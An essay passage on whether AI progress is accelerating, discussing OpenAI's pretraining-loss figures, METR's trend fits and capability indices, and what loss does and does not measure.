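In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) presents measurements that bear on whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up. Pachocki proposes tracking progress by how well a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has never seen. The measure is the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a small piece of text) that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction.

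*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (Overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), another METR report, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by 0.156 per year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

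Loss has the same problem of scale as Elo. Assuming natural logarithms, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 40% to 47%, which sounds modest. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the same change multiplies the probability of the whole passage by e^15, or about three million. Neither number measures how much more useful the model is. The link with mathematics suggests that some abilities appear after a fairly small drop in loss, but we can't predict which ones from a loss curve.

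The acceleration is evidence against a smooth slowdown, but it doesn't show that AI has started to speed up its own development. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, on computers that were already available. This would resemble the hardware overhang in chess, where computers were fast enough for much stronger programs years before anyone wrote them. gw presents this account as the one that other explanations must improve on, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

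Other measures of progress show no such break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two indices of what models can do, ECI and MCI, continued on their earlier trends. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as a chain of reasoning before an answer. Loss doesn't measure that ability. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In chess terms, measuring loss is closer to rating a network without search than to rating the complete program.

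ECI does show an earlier acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, though some observers credited AI coding assistants. Each company had one speed-up, with roughly steady progress before and after it. If AI's contribution to its own development were compounding, as in the right-hand column of Felten's comparison, each company's progress should keep getting faster. Pachocki thinks that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.
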